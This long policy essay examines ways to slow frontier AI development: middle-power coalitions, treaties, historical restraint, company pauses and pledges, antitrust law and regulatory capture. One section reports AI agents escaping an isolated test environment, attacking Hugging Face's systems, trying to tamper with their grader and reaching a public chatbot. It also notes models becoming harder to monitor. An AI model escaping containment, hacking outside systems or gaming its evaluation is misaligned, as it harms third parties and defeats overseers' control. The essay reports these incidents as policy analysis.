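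A larger group of customers would have more influence. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members to pool their markets. These countries would admit only models that had passed pre-release tests and independent audits.

A company would probably accept those terms. If the group provides 30% of its revenue, it sells each model for eight months before replacing it, and the tests take two months, complying would cost it at most a quarter of its sales to the group, or 7.5% of its revenue. Leaving the group's market would cost it 30%. But if the group demanded that the company stop training better models, the company would risk losing customers everywhere to rivals that carried on, and might prefer to give up the 30%. Market access is therefore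 more likely to secure tests than a halt. Even the tests would be hard to enforce against Chinese open models, which people can download without the developer selling anything.

### Brokering an agreement

In September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

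Such an institution could help run a conditional slowdown. But the leaders did not ask anyone to stop or slow research, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. Of the four chip suppliers in the table, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them either.

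British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made his own appeal on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he quoted a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, although the institute was highly uncertain about this. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

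- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims limits how fast companies may develop AI. A year earlier, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had proposed that Britain outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence at home and lead negotiations on an international ban.

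Downing Street named no government that had backed the compact. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Altman, but companies can't sign an agreement between states. Støre had said in September that he would welcome Britain's G20 presidency taking up the subject. Norway and Finland don't belong to the G20, but the United States and China do, and either of those two could weaken or block the compact because the group works by consensus. Trump has already rejected guardrails, writing in September that the only one AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

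Britain has some strengths as a broker. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain also plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. If the United States and China ever agreed to share tests, they could use British ones, so neither would have to adopt the other's. But the institute depends on companies for access to their models. The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute for the first time.

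Commentators disagree about how Britain could gain influence. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Robert Booth of The Guardian compares Burnham's hopes with Harold Macmillan's role as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Tom Ough of UnHerd thinks Britain could gain leverage by building on open models and greatly expanding its data centres. This might win Britain a seat at the talks, but it would also add a competitor to the race the talks were meant to restrain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) suggests a less expensive course, in which Britain uses its expertise in AI security to coordinate countries that already want to cooperate.

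### Taking in development that has left

If the United States slowed down alone, other countries could try to attract its AI companies. Researchers can emigrate, and a company can quickly copy a trained model to a data centre abroad. Large numbers of chips are harder to move. According to the Federal Reserve, only 12% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity was outside the United States and China. A company that moved would keep its best model but would have far less computing power to improve it, unless it could import more chips.

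The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed an international halt to developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that the halt could succeed even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead this coalition. Members would gather their chips in declared data centres, and an unmonitored site could hold no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

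This makes a country with no chips of its own unlikely to become a refuge if the United States and China are both determined to prevent it. But a country that already hosts large data centres could wait to see whether a slowdown lasted before deciding whether to join it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, signed the Finnish-Norwegian call but is also building one of the world's largest AI data centre complexes. The risk of such a country becoming a refuge is greatest if Washington slows its own companies but keeps exporting chips to places where they can open a subsidiary.

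### A coalition without the superpowers

MIRI's agreement needs the United States and China at the start. Other opponents of superintelligence have designed a treaty that third countries could begin by themselves. Its members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and stop importing AI services from them. If an outsider's AI research became more dangerous, all members would jointly impose stricter export controls and sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, the treaty would treat the research as an armed attack and allow members to defend themselves by force.

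The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Its designers think countries could reach this threshold without a superpower and still put pressure on one. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow. Eventually the United States or China might join to isolate the other, which would then have to join too.

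The 20 countries that first signed the Finnish-Norwegian call have roughly 15% of the world's output but only about 6% of its population. Even if all of them accepted obligations far beyond anything in the call, they would not reach the threshold. India and the whole European Union together would just about reach it, but India, France, Italy and Poland were not among the first signatories.

The treaty also has to become effective before the superpowers think superintelligence is close. In Grace's mixed game, a penalty of just over five units deters a player who faces a 20% risk of disaster and expects its rival to hold back. If the value of winning rises from ten units to 100 and nothing else changes, the penalty has to exceed 77. An embargo that would deter a government today might not deter one that expected to dominate the world within two years. This is partly why the designers include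 the right to use force. But countries that depend on the United States for defence or on China for trade would find it hard to make a believable threat to attack American or Chinese data centres.

Critics also expect Washington to break up the coalition by pressuring its members one at a time. It could offer one government better access to models and threaten another with tariffs. The designers propose punishing members that leave, but concede that the coalition would need governments deeply convinced of the danger. A government that joined mainly for commercial advantage could easily accept a better offer.

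Cooperation between middle powers in other fields offers some encouragement. When Trump threatened to invade Greenland and impose tariffs on countries that opposed him, European leaders supported Denmark and said they were ready to retaliate. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* credits this and a fierce reaction in financial markets with persuading him to settle for a security pact. But the article gives more examples of middle powers failing to act together. When Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called on them in January to unite, countries such as Brazil, South Africa and India were unsure why Canada should lead them. Europe was also resisting a specific threat over Greenland, while members of a coalition against superintelligence would have to make sacrifices now to prevent something that many of their leaders doubt will happen.

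### Whether the two powers have shut everyone else out

Some commentators think these plans overestimate what third countries can do. An article in The Brussels Times says Europe is left out of the conversation even when the subject is pacing. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing in September, and eight EU members backed the Finnish-Norwegian call, but neither visibly affected the summit between Trump and Xi later that month. The article predicts that the two powers will manage incidents between themselves, with an American club for allies and a Chinese one for developing countries, for which Beijing has already set up its World AI Cooperation Organization.

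Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. In the version published in Búsqueda, *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, he sees little chance that Europe or Japan can match the money and computing power of the leading American companies. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private companies, rather than states, are writing the rules for AI.

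These are strong reasons to doubt that third countries will win the race or join the talks between Washington and Beijing, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could help slow AI. The two powers have not agreed to anything that would slow development, so third countries have not missed a negotiation about it. A country can also withhold the equipment that others need to build leading models without building such models itself. ASML's machines, for example, are hard to replace even though Europe has no competitor to OpenAI. So far, no government has been willing to accept the consequences of refusing to supply such equipment.

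### Restraint without a treaty

Grace believes countries have held back from other technologies without a treaty. If they did the same with AI, it would not matter who took part in treaty talks.

Human cloning is good evidence for her view. Diplomats spent several years trying to negotiate a worldwide ban, but in 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration. The United States still has no federal law against human cloning. Yet no one is known to have cloned a person, although scientists have cloned many other mammals since Dolly the sheep in 1996.

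Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, is a harder test because someone has tried it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Many Chinese scientists condemned him, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

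China punished a scientist whose work might have given it a lead over other countries, though no treaty required it to. A European convention of 1997 forbids heritable gene editing, but China, the United States and Britain have not joined it. In a survey of 106 countries published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it.

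The case also shows how such restraint can fail. He finished the experiment before anyone stopped him, and the world learned of it only after the girls were born. The harm from one illegal gene-editing experiment is limited to a few people and their descendants, so punishment can protect everyone else by deterring imitators. If one AI project could cause a global catastrophe, punishment would come too late. Interest in gene editing has also revived. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up that wants to edit embryos, had looked for countries that would allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates.

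AI is harder to restrain than human cloning or embryo editing. He Jiankui acted against his government's wishes, while the leading AI companies are mostly doing what their governments want. No army needs cloned or edited children, but armed forces already use AI, and a better cyberattack model is useful as soon as it is finished. For technologies on Grace's list with great military value, such as nuclear weapons, restraint came to depend on treaties and inspections. Grace herself wonders whether the weapons on her list might not be very useful.

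The commercial difference is nearly as large. Couples who can't have children already have other fertility treatments, so a ban on cloning deprives few people of something they want, but millions of people and companies pay for AI. Restraint might be easier when there is only a small gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If older models did almost everything customers wanted, countries would lose little by giving up the newest ones. When the newest models are much better, they give up more, and each country has a stronger reason to defect.

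The gene-editing rule is also easier to define. Implanting an edited embryo is a single act that a doctor must perform in a clinic, and other doctors can recognise it as a violation. AI development happens in small steps, which rarely offer such a clear line. The closest equivalent might be letting AI systems design and train their successors without human direction. Burnham calls this a tipping point, and Chinese and Western scientists have named it a red line. Each government could ban it at home without waiting for the others, as governments did with edited embryos. But a company could cross that line inside its own data centre without anyone outside knowing, and it would have much more to gain than He Jiankui did.

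## Whether AI companies can slow down together

Alexander argued in 2022 that pressure would slow only the AI companies that could be shamed, letting the firms just behind them take the lead. He expected DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to respond to the pressure. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had held back some of their training, while Google, which owns DeepMind, had kept up its pace. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic's proposals, Google released four of its most advanced models between mid-October and 18 November.

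This looks like what Alexander predicted, but shame seems to have played little part. OpenAI's pauses came after its models attacked outside computer systems. The company best placed to gain from the pauses was also one he had considered careful, rather than Facebook or Salesforce.

### Pledges and laws

A company that slows down alone can delay the most advanced AI by little more than its own lead. If it is three months ahead and stops for six, the company in second place catches up after three months and keeps going. The delay would be somewhat longer if the followers had been relying on the leader's discoveries. If the company in second place stops alone, it doesn't delay the most advanced AI at all. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. None of them can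 therefore gain much time by slowing down alone.

Amodei's case for acting alone therefore depends on other companies imitating Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few such conversations the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it is plausible for practices that attract staff and are easy to copy. It is less plausible for a long pause, because a rival gains by not pausing.

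A conditional pledge avoids this problem, but it has to specify which rivals must join, what everyone must stop doing and how they will check compliance. OpenAI's 2018 charter, an early example, was vague on these points. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and shared its values.

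In his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation of all the leading American developers the most effective way to slow down, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But passing such a law would require a majority in Congress and a president willing to sign it, and neither existed in 2026.

### From the February retreat to the White House accord

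Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models, had committed it to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

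Anthropic had in effect adopted Alexander's argument as company policy. If leading companies are usually only a few months apart, the condition for a pause may seldom be met, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has been. Yet nine months later the company delayed a training run, even though the new policy gave it an obvious excuse to continue. Anthropic has thus done both less and more than it promised in writing.

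The summer's pauses came after failures of containment. In July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the program grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and slowed its broader development. The pause in training lasted two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

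In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its agents reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch. None of these pauses depended on a rival pausing too. They show that companies will stop for weeks to repair a specific fault, which is easier to justify to investors and staff than stopping because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

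On 12 September, between these pauses, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reached critical capabilities, would greatly reduce the risk.

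His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that only the first step was a commitment by Anthropic, while the others were demands that would also bind its competitors. It finds the commitment credible because Anthropic gives up money, secrecy and managerial freedom by making it.

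Rivals replied the same day. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk made no commitments. The replies were good evidence that the heads of rival companies no longer felt they had to defend going as fast as possible, but weak evidence that any of them would accept a particular limit.

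The White House accord of 29 September made some progress towards Amodei's first step. Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei cites the accord as support for measures similar to embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, and a company could adopt all three measures without delaying the training of its next model.

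### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic would use the time to protect the new model against theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

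The six-week delay is modest by his own September reasoning, though he called it "very substantial" given how close together the companies are. It is 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that he thought would greatly reduce the risk, and it delays only one company. Anthropic's other research can continue during the delay, so its next model may arrive less than six weeks late.

Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, in what WPXI calls the largest public offering on record. One day's trading can't show why the price rose, but the rise makes fear of how investors will react a weaker excuse for refusing a short pause.

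A second measure slows the use of AI to build better AI. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to develop future ones if the model advances the frontier, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped make the next one.

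The comparison is apt because a fixed wait matters much more when development is fast than when it is slow. The table shows how many generations of models a company could produce in a year if each generation built the next and nothing else happened during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
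| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If each generation takes 120 days, Anthropic's 14-day rule would slow development by about a tenth. If AI cut the building time to five days, a 90-day wait would still limit a company to fewer than four generations a year. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. A company could also try to make each generation a larger step, or argue that a new model was exempt because it didn't advance the frontier.

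The wait is one of five parts of the law that Amodei proposes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the others as risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses an advanced model, independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. The thresholds would probably slow development most, since the government could forbid a company to train a more capable model until its safety measures had improved. The thresholds are also the hardest part to define, and a weak definition would let every company proceed.

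Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei's answer would clarify whether Anthropic continues only because others will. If so, a verified agreement should persuade it to stop. But Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and those reasons would remain even if everyone else agreed to stop.

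### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They propose two principles for standards shared by all developers. The first is to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

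The first principle goes further than anything in Amodei's plan in one respect, because it would keep a limit on AI even if alignment research succeeded. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But a company could comply with this principle while developing AI at full speed until it reached the limit. The second principle could slow development much sooner, and it closely resembles the thresholds in Amodei's proposed law. If the two companies ever negotiated a common limit, they would disagree least about this principle.

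Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI has published its progress on this measure and calls it the closest available approximation to a model's IQ.

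Perplexity has serious defects as a basis for an agreement. The score depends on how a model divides text into pieces and on which text it has to predict. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company limited by perplexity alone could therefore keep improving its models through reasoning. OpenAI calculated the published figures with its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can confirm them.

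Altman and Brockman want the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to begin, because they report that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They don't say where the threshold should be, or who would stop a company that failed the test.

OpenAI also explains in the statement why it wants rivals to accept the same rules. It paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. But OpenAI does not specify any slowdown it would undertake if its rivals agreed to match it.

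### What outsiders can check

Most of the steps the companies took did not depend on rivals, but the larger limits they proposed depend on rivals or on Congress. It is also easier to check whether a company has kept its word on some steps than on others.

| Step | Does it depend on others? | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No | Evaluators who can see how the company uses its chips |
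| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Evaluators who can see which models are doing research |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Evaluators with access to training records |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Yes, on rivals adopting them | Nobody, until companies agree on a measure |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes, on Congress | A government agency or licensed evaluators |

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Anyone can check whether the company is releasing models, but the pause does not stop it from improving models internally. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to pre-train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

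Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. In Amodei's first essay, they verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. They could check a training run's schedule against what the company had announced. The 14-day rule would be harder to police, because evaluators would have to separate safety research, which is exempt, from work that makes models more capable.

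Anthropic has already given this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, letting it examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated, according to WPXI, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. METR published the estimate even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose head had called for slower progress. If pacing works, a later review should find that the rate has fallen from this baseline.

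The evaluators may see less than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that companies have let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, to protect trade secrets. A rival would gain a lot from learning exactly how Anthropic trains a model, so limiting access isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. But evaluators can't rule out a breach in parts of the company they can't access.

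The evaluators also may not be independent. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who will select them, and The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture a billion dollars over five years to be an evaluator. If that is right, Accenture has a reason not to offend Anthropic. A public fund that charged every developer and assigned the evaluators itself would weaken this incentive.

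Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that banking supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a broken promise but can't punish one. Publicity may still be enough for a conditional slowdown between companies, since rivals who learned of a breach could resume their own work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that prospect keeps firms to the safe pace as long as they learn of breaches quickly. It wouldn't restrain a company that expected to win before the others could catch up.

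### The antitrust problem

Under American law, a conditional slowdown is the riskiest option for AI companies, because competitors who promise each other to slow down may be making an illegal agreement. A company can legally slow down on its own, and all companies can obey a law that slows them.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court will not consider any justification. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to pace AI development as a restriction of output, in which case its safety purpose would probably not be a defense.

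One of the cases the firm cites, from 1978, is uncomfortably close to an agreement among AI companies to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that this kind of argument might persuade Congress to exempt an industry, but that a court could not accept the danger of competition as a defence.

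The first test of the law came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Stan (2026) observes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' own public statements. The complaint also cites a statement that senior employees of several companies signed in July.

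The plaintiffs oppose only private agreements between AI companies to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that they accept a company's right to slow its own work for safety, but object to "collective restraint" in place of individual responsibility. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) adds that they don't mind the companies asking the government for regulation.

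The suit looks weak on the facts known so far. Plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and since a 2007 Supreme Court decision they have needed to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which does not restrict output, and Musk promised nothing. Google also released several new models in the autumn, which makes a secret pact to slow down hard to believe. The companies' best defence may be that their public agreement with Amodei committed them to little.

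Even a weak suit can discourage companies from making a stronger agreement. A conditional slowdown needs exact terms, such as how much computing power each company may use and until when. Those terms would give future plaintiffs the evidence that the *Buist* plaintiffs lack. Companies that lose a private antitrust suit usually have to pay three times the damage they caused, and each of these companies has millions of customers.

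There are several views on how to remove this risk:

- Amodei wants the government to mediate between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
- Altman would welcome federal rules, but does not think OpenAI has to wait for an exemption or a law before it starts giving others confidence in its safety.
- Holland & Knight notes that existing protections for joint research cover pacing agreements only partly, and recommends involving the government and perhaps creating a new exemption by law.
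- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks.

Altman is right that much safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Companies can let evaluators in, publish their methods and fund joint research while each sets its own timetable, but none of this commits them to a common pace. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

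A waiver from the Justice Department would give AI companies limited protection, because customers could still sue them. The Defense Production Act offers more. It lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it for AI, Trump would have to accept that the technology is dangerous enough to justify it, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea that AI will take over the world "a HOAX".

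Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption, but a Congress willing to do that could instead require companies to slow down. An exemption would be most useful if lawmakers wanted a slowdown but couldn't agree on the details. It should be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products could easily go on to discuss prices.

### Whether the companies want to shut out competitors

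Many critics see the call for pacing as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The American Conservative expects expensive rules to protect Anthropic from new companies and perhaps from open models. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to the November essay on the grounds that a law aimed only at the leading developers would let them write the rules and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

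Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when it asked for limits. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and did not postpone the sale. The leading company has more to gain than others from rules that keep companies in their current positions, which is a reason for someone else to write the rules, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

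Regulatory capture could still be compatible with a slowdown. In 2022, Alexander imagined a rule that only three large companies could research human-level AI, and that they had to do it slowly and carefully. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he would have accepted it if nothing else worked. Having fewer competitors might even make it easier for companies to hold back. Capture would be damaging if the law kept newcomers out but let the incumbents go as fast as before.

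The parts of Amodei's proposal differ in which companies they burden most. Risk assessments and audits cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they burden newcomers more and may hardly slow the leaders. A capability threshold would mainly affect the leaders, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would reach it first, while a company training smaller models might not come near it for years. The 60- to 90-day wait would also mainly restrain companies that already use their best models to build better ones. A Congress worried about regulatory capture could exempt small developers from the assessments and audits and keep the thresholds for everyone.

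Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics some support. In September, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety and allowed the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the text. He added that the ideas about pacing were too new to have become legislative language. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still calls the terms unacceptable as an opening offer, since bargaining would probably weaken them further.

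Amodei's November essay is stricter than that draft. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. He writes, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask to remain liable. The terms Anthropic's lobbyists accept when Congress drafts a bill in 2027 will be better evidence of the company's intentions than the essay.

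OpenAI answers the charge by arguing that shared standards can coexist with competition. Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed, not just one, and want standards loose enough to allow different technical approaches. Hassabis has worked on a standards body run jointly by companies and the government, but The Tribune fears that such a body would give the industry too much influence over its own oversight.

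### Meta, Nvidia and the companies that would rather not

Not every large AI company wants a joint slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that companies can be careful without an agreement. But delaying a launch does not necessarily slow research, and if each company decides for itself when to wait, the least worried company determines how fast the industry moves.

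Alexander feared that Meta would take the lead if the other companies slowed down. Meta has more to lose from rules that freeze companies in their current positions than from the present race, because those rules would keep it behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It also lets anyone download some of its models, and a rule requiring developers to monitor how people use their models would be hard to apply to those.

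Nvidia sells the chips that the other companies train on, so a limit on computing power would reduce its sales whichever company was ahead. Its co-founder Jensen Huang has long opposed Amodei's warnings. In 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of thinking the technology so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had argued for transparency rules for all developers, including Anthropic.

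Nvidia could undermine a voluntary slowdown by selling less careful companies the chips that their more careful competitors declined to buy. An agreement between developers would therefore be more stable if it covered chip purchases, but that would make it look more like an illegal restraint of trade. Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House accord, which did not call for either company to slow down. Congress would probably have to pass a binding limit over their objections.

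## Whether asking for a slowdown betrays AI researchers

Limiting AI companies would also limit their researchers, and safety advocates have long worried that asking for limits would turn those researchers against them. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treated this as a choice between cooperating and defecting, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies had already shown goodwill, and he hoped for further favours. Hassabis had sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down as it neared superintelligence, and Alexander thought that other friendly companies might join him.

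Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expected a campaign for regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. In a passage Grace quotes, he added that the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

Writers on the forums of effective altruism, a movement that included many early safety advocates, had made similar predictions. One argued that AI researchers were much more powerful than safety advocates and mostly indifferent to them, but would become hostile if they learned of an attempt to slow their work. This writer compared open campaigning to living under a totalitarian regime and telling everyone that it ought to fall. Another replied that AI researchers are not tyrants, and that they had reason to be wary of another ill-informed campaign after seeing those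 against vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

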